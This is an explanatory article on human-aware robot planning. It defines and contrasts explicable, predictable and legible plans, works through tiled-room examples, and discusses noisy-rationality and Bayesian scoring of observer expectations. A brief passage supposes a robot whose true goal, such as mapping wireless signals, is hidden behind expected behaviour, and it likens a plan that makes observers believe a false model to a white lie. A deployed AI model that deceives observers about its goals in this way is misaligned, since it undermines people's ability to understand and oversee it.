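# Explicable and Predictable Plans in Human-Aware Planning: How They Differ and How They Are Measured

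## What does it mean for a plan to be explicable or predictable?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Engineers usually judge such a sequence by whether it works and how much time or other resources it uses. People watching a robot in a kitchen, a warehouse or a collapsed building form beliefs about what it is doing and what it will do next. Human-aware planning also takes these beliefs into account when choosing a plan.

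Much of the research concerns two properties that make a plan easier for people to deal with. A plan is *explicable* if it matches what the observer expects, and *predictable* if the observer can anticipate how it will continue. The two properties are distinct, though they sound alike, and the difference causes the most trouble when researchers try to measure either one.

### Plans, prefixes and completions

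A planning problem consists of a set of states, actions that turn one state into another, an initial state and a goal. A state is a complete description of the situation being modeled, for example that the block is on the table, the robot's gripper is empty and the lamp is on. Each action has preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it, effects on the state, and a cost, which might stand for time, energy or distance. The goal normally specifies only a few facts, so a robot that has to put a block on a shelf succeeds whether the lamp is on or off. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses this formulation throughout, and much of the research on explicable task plans uses it or something close to it.

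A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds. Its cost is the total cost of its actions, and it is optimal if no other plan for the same problem has a lower cost. A problem can have several optimal plans. For example, a robot that must visit two equally distant shelves may be able to start with either one at the same total cost.

An observer sees a plan unfold one action at a time. The actions seen so far are the *prefix*, and a *completion* is any way of continuing from there to the goal. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) gives the example of a robot that must carry a block to another location, which it can reach by taking five steps to the left or five steps to the right. Before the robot moves, an observer who knows the goal has two sensible completions to choose between. After one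 step to the left, only the left-hand route looks sensible. Other completions are still possible, since the robot could turn round or wander in circles first. The observer's beliefs about the robot determine which completions they take seriously.

### Two models of one robot

An agent plans with a model of itself and its surroundings that specifies the available actions, their costs and the goal. The observer has beliefs about the same things, and these beliefs make up the observer's *mental model* of the agent, which may be wrong or less detailed than the agent's own model. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, treats this mental model as a basic part of human-aware planning. The planner in that paper uses its own model, an estimate of what the person can do, and the person's model of the planner. The estimate of the person's abilities matters when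 human and robot share the work. In most research on explicability and predictability, the person only watches, so the two models that matter are the agent's own and the observer's model of the agent.

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others "theory of mind". Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, argue that a robot planning for an observer needs a second-order version of it, because the robot's planner has to estimate the observer's beliefs about the robot, which it can never know for certain. The planner also can't always do what the person expects because, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, the expected plan may be impossible for the robot or very inefficient.

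*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of what happens when the robot's model differs from the observer's. A robot has to darken a room that is too bright, and it can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights, or break the light bulbs. Suppose the robot has difficulty moving about, but the people in the room don't know this. Breaking the bulbs may then be the robot's optimal plan because it avoids crossing the room. The plan makes no sense to observers who think the robot could easily go over to the switch. Both may have reasoned correctly from their different assumptions about how hard it is for the robot to move.

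People do not expect a robot to smash light bulbs, and they also do not want it to, which is partly why the example is vivid. A person could hold either view without the other, so when experimenters ask people to rate plans, the ratings could reflect either one.

Other mismatches are more mundane and probably more typical. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a 2017 paper on how robots can explain their plans, uses the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arms and crouch before it moves. To someone who doesn't know this, these steps look pointless when Fetch performs them between picking up a block and setting off with it. In the search-and-rescue scenario of Chakraborti and colleagues, a commander outside a damaged building follows a robot on a map drawn before the disaster. Rubble has since closed some routes and opened others, so a sensible path can look like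 a detour on the old map. The Fetch observer is missing a precondition of an action, the commander has the wrong initial state, and the people in the room with the light bulbs are wrong about a cost.

The robot can deal with such a gap by accepting a suboptimal plan that is closer to what people expect, or by keeping its optimal plan and explaining it, which means telling the observer the facts that the mental model lacks. Sometimes a designer can rearrange the surroundings instead. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a restaurant robot that cannot pass between two tables and has to go round them, while the customers, who do not know this, expect it to come straight through. Two barriers would lead the customers to expect the longer route, making the robot's unchanged path explicable.

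### Explicable, predictable, legible

Explicability is how closely a plan matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Usually several plans would seem reasonable to the observer, and a plan is explicable to the degree that it matches or comes close to one of them. This is why the restaurant robot can do its job well and still follow a plan that isn't explicable.

Predictability is how well an observer who knows the goal can anticipate the rest of a plan from its prefix. This is easier when the prefix leaves fewer plausible completions. A reasonable plan can still be hard to predict if the observer cannot tell which of several reasonable plans it is.

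A third property, *legibility*, applies when the observer does not know the agent's goal. Behaviour is legible if it reveals which of several possible goals the agent is pursuing.

A household robot helping with dinner can illustrate legibility, predictability and explicability. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes such a robot picking up a knife. The robot acts legibly if its movements make clear to a person who has not been following that it is about to slice vegetables. Once the person knows that, the robot acts predictably if they can foresee the order in which it will cut the vegetables, which lets them have the next one washed and ready. To extend the example to explicability, suppose that the robot carries every carrot to a windowsill at the far end of the kitchen and cuts it there, because its camera works badly under the kitchen lamp.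 The cook does not know about the camera problem. They understand the goal but would not expect a robot to slice carrots this way, so the plan is inexplicable, even if by the third carrot they can foresee every step.

According to Sreedharan and colleagues, behaviour is inexplicable because the person misunderstands the agent's model, and unpredictable because the person does not know which plan the agent is following. Correcting the misunderstanding does not necessarily reveal the plan. A cook who understood the camera would no longer be puzzled by the windowsill, but might still not know whether the onions or the peppers came next. In *Explicability?*, a survey that tried to organize the field's vocabulary, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) suspect that people will have less need for explicable behaviour as they get used to an agent's quirks. They expect the need for predictable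 behaviour to last, because people must still coordinate with an agent that they understand completely.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that predictability may matter little where robots and people do not interact closely. A person working at the other end of a warehouse does not need to know a robot's next move, but a robot that seems to be malfunctioning will still distract them.

### From robot motion to task plans

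The distinction began in research on robot arms, which contrasted predictability with legibility rather than explicability. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects, is different from legible motion, which makes the robot's intentions clear, and that the two properties often conflict. Roboticists had often treated legibility as a by-product of predictability. For example, a robot hand might reach for a green object that stands near a red one. An observer would expect the hand to move straight toward the green object, but early in that movement it could be heading for either. Swinging wide, away from the red object, would make the target obvious sooner, but the observer would not expect that motion.

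Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish legibility from predictability by the direction of the observer's inference. Legibility supports inference from action to goal, as when an observer sees someone pouring beans into a grinder and infers that the person wants coffee. Predictability supports inference from goal to action, as when an observer knows that the person wants coffee and infers that beans will go into the grinder. They compare this to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when somebody else has to read the result, but use their habitual scrawl in a diary. The scrawl is predictable in the sense that their friends would expect to find it there.

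In this early work, "predictable" means matching what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Planning researchers now call nearly the same property "explicable."

Zhang and colleagues introduced the term "explicable" when they took up the problem for task planning, where a plan is a series of discrete actions such as loading, carrying and storing, not a path through space. A motion planner can generally assume that people expect short, direct paths. In task planning, though, people may have very different ideas of how a robot should tidy a room, for example, and the planner has to learn those ideas because they are hidden from it. Zhang and colleagues proposed that people make sense of a robot's actions by attaching tasks to them, so that a string of arm movements becomes "picking up cup". They called a plan more explicable the more easily people can attach tasks to its actions, and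 more predictable the more easily people can say which task comes next. They also noted that legibility in the motion research was analogous to their predictability. Within a few years, the meaning of "predictable" had shifted from matching people's expectations to letting people foresee what comes next, and "explicable" covered much of the old meaning.

In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues complained of "overlapping, and sometimes conflicting, semantics". Later writers have mostly kept to the definitions given above, but not always strictly. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, describe explicable behaviour as conforming to the observer's expectations, then explain that such behaviour appears to have some purpose. Appearing to have a purpose is a weaker requirement, because the robot at the windowsill clearly has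 one even though nobody expected it to go there.

Explicability and predictability are harder to measure than to define, because experimenters cannot observe a person's expectations directly. They instead ask people to label the actions, score the plan or guess the next move, and each of these tasks can pick up both properties at once. A person may guess the next action correctly because they expected the whole plan from the start, or because a strange opening has left only one way to finish. A low score may mean that the plan was not what the person expected, or that they could not see where it was heading. People can also often say what an action is for without having expected it, which is roughly Chakraborti and colleagues' objection to the 2015 labelling measure. A study can therefore report explicability when its scores partly reflect predictability, or the reverse, and an engineer who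 tunes a robot to those scores may improve a property that the study did not set out to measure.

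## Can a plan have one property without the other?

A plan can have either property without the other, as the example of the robot with the carrots showed. Chakraborti and colleagues give formal definitions that let readers check such cases by counting completions.

### Counting completions

Under these definitions, a partly executed plan is explicable if some completion reaches the goal in the agent's own model, so that the agent can finish the job, and some completion reaches the goal in the observer's model, so that the observer can make sense of what they have seen. A predictable plan must meet both requirements and should also have as few completions as possible in the observer's model.

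The number of possible completions depends on which plans the observer accepts, which might be any plan that reaches the goal or only optimal ones. If the observer accepts any plan that reaches the goal, almost nothing the robot does is inexplicable, because it can still get there after going in circles for an hour. The number of possible completions is also unlimited, because the robot could always add another circle. The definitions are more useful when the observer expects the robot to be reasonably efficient.

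Explicability and predictability are both matters of degree, and Sreedharan and colleagues give a score for each. A plan's explicability score is higher when its distance from the nearest plan the observer expects is smaller. They leave open how to measure this distance. Suppose a person expects a delivery robot to visit the kitchen and then the office, but it visits the office first at the same total cost. The distance between the two plans is zero if measured by cost, but greater than zero if measured by the order of actions.

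The predictability score applies to a plan's prefix rather than the whole plan. It is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of completions the prefix has in the observer's model. At each step, a robot that plans with this score picks the action that leaves the fewest completions.

### Four plans in one room

In this example, a robot moves around a room with a tiled floor, three rows deep and several columns wide. It starts in the bottom row, and its goal is in the top row, two columns to the right. Each move takes it one tile up, down, left or right, and all moves cost the same. The observer can see the whole room, knows the goal and expects the robot to take a shortest route.

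A shortest route consists of two moves right and two moves up, in any order. All six possible routes are explicable because the observer would accept any of them. If the robot begins with right, right, the only completion is up, up, so the predictability score is 1. If it begins with right, up, there are two completions (right, up and up, right), so the score is 1/2.

If there is also a door in the wall beside the robot's starting tile, the robot can leave through it and follow a corridor around the outside of the room to the goal. The door locks behind the robot, and this route takes 16 moves. The robot may have a good reason to choose it, such as an arm that sticks out and could hit something in the room. Chakraborti and colleagues give this reason for a detour in their own grid example. An observer who doesn't know about the arm sees a plan that is 12 moves too long, so the plan is inexplicable.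 Once the door has closed, though, they know exactly how the robot will continue.

The robot could also wander about the room. After two moves to the left, it is four columns and two rows from its goal, which it can reach by 15 equally short routes. The observer did not expect these moves and cannot tell what will follow them. They may also doubt that the robot will take a short route at all.

After two moves, the four plans compare as follows.

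| First two moves | Length of whole plan | Shortest completions left | Explicable? | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Right, up | 4 | 2 | Yes | Less so |
| Through the door, along the corridor | 16 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Left, left | 8 or more | 15 | No | No |

Explicability can describe a plan as a whole, but predictability always describes a plan at a particular point, so the last column would be different at another point. After three moves, each of the six shortest routes has only one possible completion, so the robot that began with right, up is as predictable as the one that began with right, right.

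The corridor plan also reveals a problem with the formal definition of predictability, which considers the whole plan from the initial state, including the moves the robot has already made. If an observer accepts only shortest routes, a robot in the corridor has no acceptable completion, because it can no longer reach the goal in a total of four moves. The count under this definition is therefore zero, not one, and the plan fails the definition's built-in requirement of explicability. Yet Chakraborti and colleagues also write that a predictable plan can be inexplicable, and they illustrate this with a drawing. The definition and this claim are consistent only if the observer ignores the earlier moves and considers the best ways to finish from the robot's current position. Fisac and colleagues calculate predictability this way, comparing only the costs of the remaining actions, and the table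 above does the same. This is also probably closer to how people think, since someone who sees a robot in an unexpected corridor does not conclude that it has no way of reaching its goal.

Even then, the lock on the door matters, because without it the shortest way to finish from just inside the corridor would be to turn round and cross the room. For the first five moves, an observer who recalculated after every move would expect the robot to turn back. A real person would more likely assume that a robot that had entered the corridor meant to go through it. Counting shortest completions is a convenient model of an observer, but it leaves out this kind of inference. Chakraborti and colleagues avoid the problem by not allowing the agent in their grid to go backwards.

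Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, tested something close to the corridor plan on people. They programmed an agent to choose routes on which an observer would make the fewest mistakes when guessing its next move. In mazes made up of rooms and corridors, it took a long, narrow corridor rather than a shorter route through open rooms. When it had to cross a room, it went to the nearest wall that led to the exit and followed it. Seventeen people watched the agent and guessed each move by pressing an arrow key. In the largest maze, they made 2.8 mistakes on average, compared with 13.3 for an agent that picked at random among the best moves and 10.7 for one that had a fixed order of preference among them.

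The predictable agent's route through this maze was only about 2% longer than the shortest one. Participants still often said that its initial choice could be surprising, particularly in this maze and when they had already watched the other agents, but they predicted its route better. This evidence of surprise is informal because the researchers asked about it afterwards and did not measure how well each route matched participants' expectations.

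### The next move, the next task or the whole remainder

How predictable a robot is also depends on what the observer has to predict. Suppose the robot in the tiled room has made one move to the right. It can finish with right-up-up, up-right-up or up-up-right. If the observer thinks these are equally likely, guessing "up" for the next move has a two in three chance of being right, but a guess about all three remaining moves has at most a one in three chance.

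These figures assume that the robot is equally likely to choose any complete route. If it instead chose at random at each tile where two directions are equally good, its next move would be "up" only half the time. The completion right, up, up would have a probability of one half, because the robot has no choices left after a second move to the right. Fisac and colleagues assign probabilities to whole plans according to their cost, so equally short routes are equally likely. The observer modelled by Lepers and colleagues picks at random among the best next moves. Two reasonable models can therefore give different values for the predictability of the same robot on the same tile.

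Lepers and colleagues had practical reasons for working one step at a time. Nobody can foresee a complete path when chance affects what happens, and the number of possible paths grows very quickly with distance. A robot that has to go ten tiles across and ten up has 184,756 shortest routes. An observer could not realistically name the right one, even though many of the individual moves might be easy to guess.

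The method adds up the mistakes an observer is likely to make in predicting the robot's moves. In the small room, if the robot moves right, right, up, up, the observer has an even chance of mispredicting each of the first two moves and will predict the rest correctly, so the average is one mistake. Right, up, right, up has a third uncertain move, which raises the average to one and a half. The corridor also leads to one mistake, because the observer is certain to mispredict the turn through the door but can predict every move after it. A robot that chose plans only by the number of mistakes could therefore take either the 4-move route along the wall or the 16-move corridor. If the goal were three rows and three columns away, it would choose a corridor of this kind.

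Predicting an agent's move is also different from predicting where the move will lead. Some mazes in this research had slippery cells, where the agent had a 50% chance of moving two cells instead of one. An observer could be sure which way the agent would try to go but not where it would end up. One maze had two corridors, one of them slippery, that took the same time on average. An agent planning for predictable positions avoided the slippery corridor, while an agent planning for predictable actions had no preference.

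Zhang and colleagues asked about the next task, which is a coarser level of prediction. A person may be certain that a warehouse robot will store a box after collecting it, but have no idea which aisle it will use. If an observer thinks of crossing the tiled room as a single task, all six shortest routes are equally predictable at this level. Conversely, it may be obvious that a robot in a room with one exit will leave through the door, but not what it will do on the other side. A high score for predicting tasks therefore does not mean that people can anticipate the robot's movements, which someone working beside it may need to do.

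### An observer can be certain and wrong

An observer with few completions to choose from is more certain but can still be wrong. After the robot moves right twice, the observer expects it to finish with up, up. Suppose the tile above the robot is wet and only the robot's sensors can detect this, so the robot moves one more tile to the right, then goes up twice and back to the left. The predictability score given by Sreedharan and colleagues is at its maximum just before the observer's prediction fails, because the score depends only on the prefix and the observer's model, not on what the robot does next.

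The survey's formal definition has the same weakness while a plan is still under way. It requires a completion that works for the agent and a completion that works for the observer, but the two can differ. The robot can be about to go round the wet tile while the observer is sure the robot will cross it.

Other measures do depend on the robot's actual plan. Fisac and colleagues use the probability that the observer correctly infers the remaining actions. Lepers and colleagues count wrong guesses. Zhang and colleagues count a prediction of the next task as correct only if it agrees with how the observer later labels the robot's actions.

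If an observer gives the robot's actual remaining plan a probability of 90%, they are confident and correct, but if they give it 5%, they may either have no idea what the robot will do or be almost certain of a different plan. In a shared workspace, a person who has no idea will probably wait and watch, while a person who is certain and wrong may step into the robot's path. Experimenters can distinguish these two cases only if they record how sure people were as well as what they guessed.

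A robot also has to estimate the observer's model, and the estimate may be wrong even when the observer understands the robot well. Lepers and colleagues expected people to make 24 mistakes across seven mazes when watching the agent with fixed preferences among equally good moves. People made only 17.8 on average, because they soon noticed those preferences. Several routes were equally short, so counting shortest routes made the agent look harder to predict than it was for someone who had watched it for a while.

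People can predict a plan correctly without understanding what it is for. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the goal an observer has in mind need not be the agent's true goal. For example, a robot whose real purpose is to map a building's wireless signal might carry a parcel across an office exactly as people expect. Its behaviour would be both explicable and predictable as long as it delivered the parcel.

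### Before, during and after a plan

An observer can judge a robot's plan *online*, as it unfolds, or *offline*, after seeing the complete plan. Explicability applies in both settings. Online, the actions so far are explicable if they could be the start of a plan that the observer would accept. If a robot moves right and up and then spends ten minutes circling the room, its first two moves are explicable, but its plan as a whole is not. The corridor plan is inexplicable from the first move, and a predictable continuation does not make it explicable.

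Predictability normally makes sense only online, because a finished plan leaves nothing to predict. It can still apply afterward if the observer could not see everything. For example, someone watching through a camera that covers only half of a room may not know which route the robot took, even once it has reached its goal. Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a setting in which the observer doesn't mind if the first few actions look odd and cares only about what happens after them. Fisac and colleagues' t-predictability, which is predictability after a fixed number of actions, belongs to this setting.

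Both properties can rise and fall during a plan. If the robot in the tiled room keeps to a shortest route, the number of shortest completions only goes down, from six to three and then to two or one. The number can go up again when the robot does something unexpected. After two moves right, only one shortest completion remains. If the robot then moves right again, it overshoots by a column and has three shortest ways to finish, so its predictability score drops from 1 to 1/3.

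Chakraborti and colleagues give two reasons why an observer may change their mind about whether a plan is explicable. One is that people are imperfect planners. A person may think that a robot has set off in the wrong direction, then remember that the nearer staircase doesn't go all the way up and realize that the robot has been taking the quickest route. The other is that people learn about a robot by watching it. After seeing it go round several rugs, an observer may conclude that it cannot cross them, and the detours will then make sense.

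A robot can cause such a change on purpose. Chakraborti and colleagues discuss *explanatory actions*, which a robot takes to change the observer's beliefs about it. A rescue robot might turn its camera toward a blocked doorway before taking a longer route, so that the commander can see why. The commander could not have predicted that the robot would do this, but afterward the rest of the plan is explicable. Such plans are therefore explicable without being predictable, even if there is only one sensible route.

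However, a plan that is predictable before the robot acts must also be explicable. At that point, the observer can base a prediction only on what they expect the robot to do, so any plan they can anticipate must be one they expect. Nobody who expected a four-move trip across the room would have guessed the corridor plan in advance. It became predictable only after the robot had gone through the door and the observer could reason from that surprising prefix.

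A plan can be explicable without being predictable, even at the start. All six shortest routes across the room are explicable, but an observer who guesses the robot's route in advance will be right only one time in six.

### How "predictable" changed its meaning

Dragan and colleagues defined predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer expects. In the longer account of this work, Dragan and Srinivasa suggest measuring the match as a distance between the actual movement and the one the observer imagined before it began. Sreedharan and colleagues also base their explicability score on a distance from what the observer expects.

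The main difference is that the observer in the earlier work expects a single movement, the most efficient one. Matching that expectation is then the same as being easy to guess in advance, so "predictable" is a natural word for both. Task plans often have several equally good versions, as in the tiled room, so the two properties need separate terms.

Dragan and Srinivasa calculate predictability as exp(−C), where C is the cost of the movement as the observer sees it. In the tiled room, each of the six shortest routes has a cost of 4, so they all get the same score. That is right if the score is meant to show whether the observer would accept the route. But a route would get the same score if it were the only shortest one and the observer could be sure of it. To find the probability that the observer will guess a particular route, one has to compare its score with those of all the alternatives.

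Fisac and colleagues make this comparison. They describe their measure as a generalization of the earlier one, because before any actions it gives the probability of the entire plan. At that point every plan has the same alternatives, so the plan the observer considers optimal scores highest on either formula. After the first action, different prefixes leave different alternatives, and the plan that is easiest to predict may no longer be the optimal one.

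Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments measured predictability in the older sense. Participants saw a character in its starting position and drew the path they expected it to take to one of two nearby objects. They then watched a video of the movement and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched their expectation. The drawing was a prediction made before the movement began. Participants gave the rating after the movement ended, by comparing it with what they had expected, so in current terms the rating measured explicability.

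The characters were a moving point on a screen, a person, and a two-armed robot called HERB. For the point and the person, a direct reach matched expectations better than one that swung wide to make the target clear. For HERB it did not, although the formula scored the direct reach higher, 0.54 against 0.42. Five other people were then asked how they thought HERB would move, and they gave five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was so big that a direct reach would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. The formula assumed a preference for short, smooth movements, which these observers did not expect from HERB. It may be reasonable to assume that one observer expects a single movement, but different observers did not expect the same one, even for a simple reach.

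Researchers have continued to use "predictable" in both senses. Miura and Zilberstein developed a general framework for agents that take an observer into account and, according to Lepers and colleagues, offered two versions of predictability. One follows Dragan and colleagues and amounts to choosing the best plan for the task. The other follows Fisac and colleagues and is based on the probability of the whole remaining plan. In the tiled room, any of the six shortest routes would satisfy the first version. Persiani and Hellström equate the most rational plans with predictable ones, assuming that observers regard rational actions as predictable. They also note that "explicable", "predictable" and "legible" have "subtle yet relevant differences".

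"Legible" has also been used in several senses. Dragan and Srinivasa mention an earlier definition under which legible behaviour both expressed the robot's intentions and matched expectations. Other researchers call behaviour that reveals the agent's goal "transparent", which Chakraborti and colleagues treat as a synonym for "legible". Sreedharan and colleagues use "plan legibility" for cases where an observer with a limited view knows the goal but is unsure which plan the robot is following, so their term is related to predictability. Zhang and colleagues probably found it natural to compare legibility with their own idea of predictability because their observers had to predict the next task. A task is a small goal, so predicting the next one is somewhat like working out where a moving hand is going.

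The meaning of "explicable" has also varied somewhat. Chakraborti and colleagues found it confusing that Zhang and colleagues used explicability and predictability as two measures of progress toward the same aim, producing plans closer to what people expect. Fisac and colleagues interpreted explicability as a measure of whether there is still any way to reach the goal. By that standard, the robot wandering about the tiled room would be explicable as long as it could still get to the other side.

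## What changes when the observer is unsure how the agent works?

The observer of the tiled room expected a shortest route and never doubted their idea of how the robot worked, even after it went through the door. Real observers allow for a little inefficiency, and if the robot behaves strangely enough, they begin to wonder whether they have misunderstood it. A model that includes both kinds of doubt lets us calculate explicability and predictability from the same beliefs and see how strongly the two measures correlate.

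### Expecting a robot to be roughly efficient

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues note that most research on interpretable behaviour assumes perfectly rational people and robots. The usual exception is *noisy rationality*, which gives every feasible plan some probability but makes cheaper plans exponentially more likely:

P(plan) = exp(−β × cost of the plan) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all feasible plans

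Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The coefficient β (beta), which Fisac and colleagues call the rationality coefficient, represents how strongly the observer expects the robot to prefer low-cost plans. When β is zero, the observer thinks the robot is indifferent to cost, so all plans are equally likely. As β grows without limit, the probability of the optimal plan approaches 1, or, if there are several optimal plans, their probabilities become equal and their total approaches 1.

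Suppose a robot has only two routes, one of 4 moves and one of 6. If β is 0.1, the observer gives the shorter route a probability of 0.55. The probability rises to 0.88 if β is 1, and to above 0.9999 if β is 5. In the tiled room, an observer with a β of 1 considers the 16-move corridor about 163,000 times less likely than any one of the 4-move routes.

These probabilities depend only on differences in cost. Routes of 104 and 106 moves would get the same probabilities as routes of 4 and 6, although a person would probably find two wasted moves harder to notice on the longer routes. The right value of β also depends on the units of cost. If each move takes two seconds and the planner counts seconds instead of moves, β must be halved to give the same probabilities.

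Fisac and colleagues adapted the model from psychological research on how people infer goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through simple mazes with three marked goals. They told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien, paused the animation at various points, and asked how likely each goal was. Participants' answers depended on routes the alien had not taken. If it went round a wall with a gap in it, they thought it was less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached more quickly through the gap.

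The version of the model that fitted these answers best had a β of 2 and allowed the alien to change its goal along the way. That value can't simply go into the formula above, because Baker and colleagues applied noisy rationality to each action separately, not to whole plans. Their comparison of versions also shows that the best β can depend on what else the model assumes. If the model allows only one fixed goal, it can fit a detour only by lowering β, which means treating the alien as more erratic. An observer might instead think that the alien had changed its mind or had something to do on the way.

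A low β can also describe the observer's own limits, such as being unable to tell which of two similar routes is shorter. An experimenter who estimates a low β from people's answers therefore doesn't know whether they thought the robot was careless or were bad at judging distances.

The critics of noisy rationality are mostly researchers who use it to describe human behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that random noise cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally, and *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes the model's poor match with human behaviour as a bottleneck for human-robot interaction. These objections apply only partly to explicability and predictability, where the formula describes what a person expects of a robot, since people may well expect a robot to be more consistent than they are.

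### Allowing for a robot nobody has thought of

An observer with only one model of the robot can never conclude that the model is wrong, whatever the value of β. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), by Sreedharan, Chakraborti and three colleagues, addressed this. A revised version appeared at IJCAI, a major AI conference, as *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2021).

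In their example, a floor manager watches an office robot. The manager thinks the robot is probably delivering either coffee or mail, but knows it could be doing something else. Each possibility is a separate model of the robot, and the manager starts with a *prior* probability for each. After seeing the robot act, the manager multiplies each prior by the probability of those actions under that model, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The updated probabilities are called *posteriors*, and this method of updating is Bayes' rule.

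The last model in the list is an "unknown" model, which represents the possibility that none of the others is right. It gives every feasible behaviour the same small probability, as noisy rationality does when β is zero. The manager at first considers the unknown model less likely than any of the explicit ones. But if the robot does something that is very improbable under both the coffee and mail models, the manager comes to consider the unknown model more likely, because it gives that behaviour the same probability as any other.

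Every behaviour can have the same probability only if the number of behaviours is finite. The office robot can move only down, left or right and can never enter the same cell twice, so the manager could in principle list all its routes. If a robot can go round in circles, the researcher has to set a maximum plan length, and that choice affects the scores.

The unknown model also only roughly represents what a puzzled person believes, because it describes a robot that acts at random. A manager who sees the robot disappear behind a filing cabinet is more likely to think it has an errand there. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that people who watch a robot for longer would form specific new hypotheses, and that a fuller theory would need to identify them. Some of the same researchers had suggested earlier that people may be less surprised when they see similar odd behaviour a second time, and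 these new hypotheses could partly explain why.

### Calculating both properties from the same beliefs

In this account, explicability is the posterior probability that the unknown model is false, or equivalently, the total posterior of all the explicit models. That total can belong to one model or be spread over several, so a robot that sets off in a direction consistent with delivering either coffee or mail can be highly explicable even though the manager can't tell which it is delivering.

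Legibility is the part of this total that belongs to models with the robot's true goal, so it can't exceed explicability. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible. Without the unknown model, a robot could make its goal legible by taking an absurd detour, as long as the detour made even less sense for any other goal. A manager who considers the unknown model may instead see the detour and decide that the robot isn't delivering anything.

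A plan can be explicable even if none of the explicit models is correct. If the robot conforms to a false model, the observer can become almost certain that the model is true. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie.

Predictability is the probability that the observer gives to the robot's actual completion after seeing the prefix. The observer works out how likely that completion is under each model, then takes an average that gives more weight to the more probable models:

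P(completion | prefix) = the sum over all models of P(completion | prefix, model) × P(model | prefix)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term in the IJCAI version is the prior, P(model), but it should be the posterior, P(model | prefix). The 2020 version has the same error. Baker and colleagues use the posterior in their equivalent formula for predicting an agent's future actions.

The difference can be large. Suppose the manager initially thinks that coffee and mail are equally likely and gives the unknown model no weight. The robot then makes a turn that has a 98% probability if it is delivering coffee and 2% if it is delivering mail. From there, a robot with coffee would go straight on and a robot with mail would turn left. The manager is now 98% sure that the robot has coffee, and therefore that it will go straight on. The printed formula gives 50%, as though the manager had learned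 nothing from the turn.

The error has no effect before the first action, because the prior and the posterior are then the same, or when the observer considers only one model. Sreedharan and colleagues use the formula with a single model to show that the measure of Fisac and colleagues is a special case of their own account, so that result still holds.

The paper says the unknown model should have less influence on predictability because it treats all completions alike. That is reasonable if the unknown model always keeps its small prior weight, but an odd prefix can give it nearly all the weight. Suppose an observer gives a known model of the robot a prior of 0.9 and the unknown model 0.1. The robot makes an opening move that has a probability of only 0.001 under the known model, which allows just one completion after it. Of 100 feasible plans, 20 begin with this move, so its probability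 under the unknown model is 0.2. After seeing the move, the observer is about 96% sure that the unknown model is the right one. The completion that the known model allows then has a probability of only 0.09, while the printed formula gives 0.905 because it uses the prior weights.

Fisac and colleagues' observer has no unknown model and would give this completion a probability of 1. The disagreement matters for robots that make a surprising first move to make the rest of the plan obvious. This strategy works if people still assume the robot is efficient after the surprise, but it could fail if the surprise makes them stop.

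An unexpected action interferes less with prediction if the agent would then take the same route for every plausible goal. In the office example, one odd prefix takes the robot to a corridor. It would go down that corridor with either coffee or mail, so the manager can predict the route without knowing which it is carrying. The 2020 version presents this prefix as predictable but not explicable.

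### One hundred plans

An example shows how differently the two scores behave. A robot has 100 feasible plans. The observer gives a prior of 0.9 to a known model, in which the robot always chooses an optimal plan, with equal probability if there are several. The observer gives the remaining 0.1 to an unknown model, in which each of the 100 plans has a probability of 0.01. The robot actually follows an optimal plan.

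If there is only one optimal plan, the observer gives it a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901 before the robot moves, which is the plan's predictability at that point. Once the robot has finished, the observer judges how likely it is that the plan came from the known model. That model contributes 0.9 of the 0.901, so the plan's explicability is 0.9 ÷ 0.901, or about 0.999.

If there are ten optimal plans, the known model gives each a probability of 0.1. Predictability is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.091, and explicability is 0.09 ÷ 0.091, or 0.989.

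| Number of optimal plans | Predictability before the first action | Explicability of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.901 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.989 |
| 50 | 0.019 | 0.947 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.900 |

Both scores fall as the number of optimal plans rises, but predictability falls much faster. With ten optimal plans, predictability is about a tenth of what it was with one, because the probability is split among ten plans. Explicability is only one percentage point lower, because it depends on the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and the robot's plan is still ten times as likely under the known model as under the unknown one. When all 100 plans are optimal, both models assign every plan the same probability, so the observer learns nothing from watching and explicability stays at the prior of 0.9.

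The small drop in explicability is odd, because few people would be more puzzled by a robot that chose one of ten equally good routes than by one that took the only good route. It occurs because, in this account, explicability depends partly on how probable the plan was, and each of ten equally good plans is less probable than a single best plan. Explicability, as defined here, therefore also measures predictability to a small degree.

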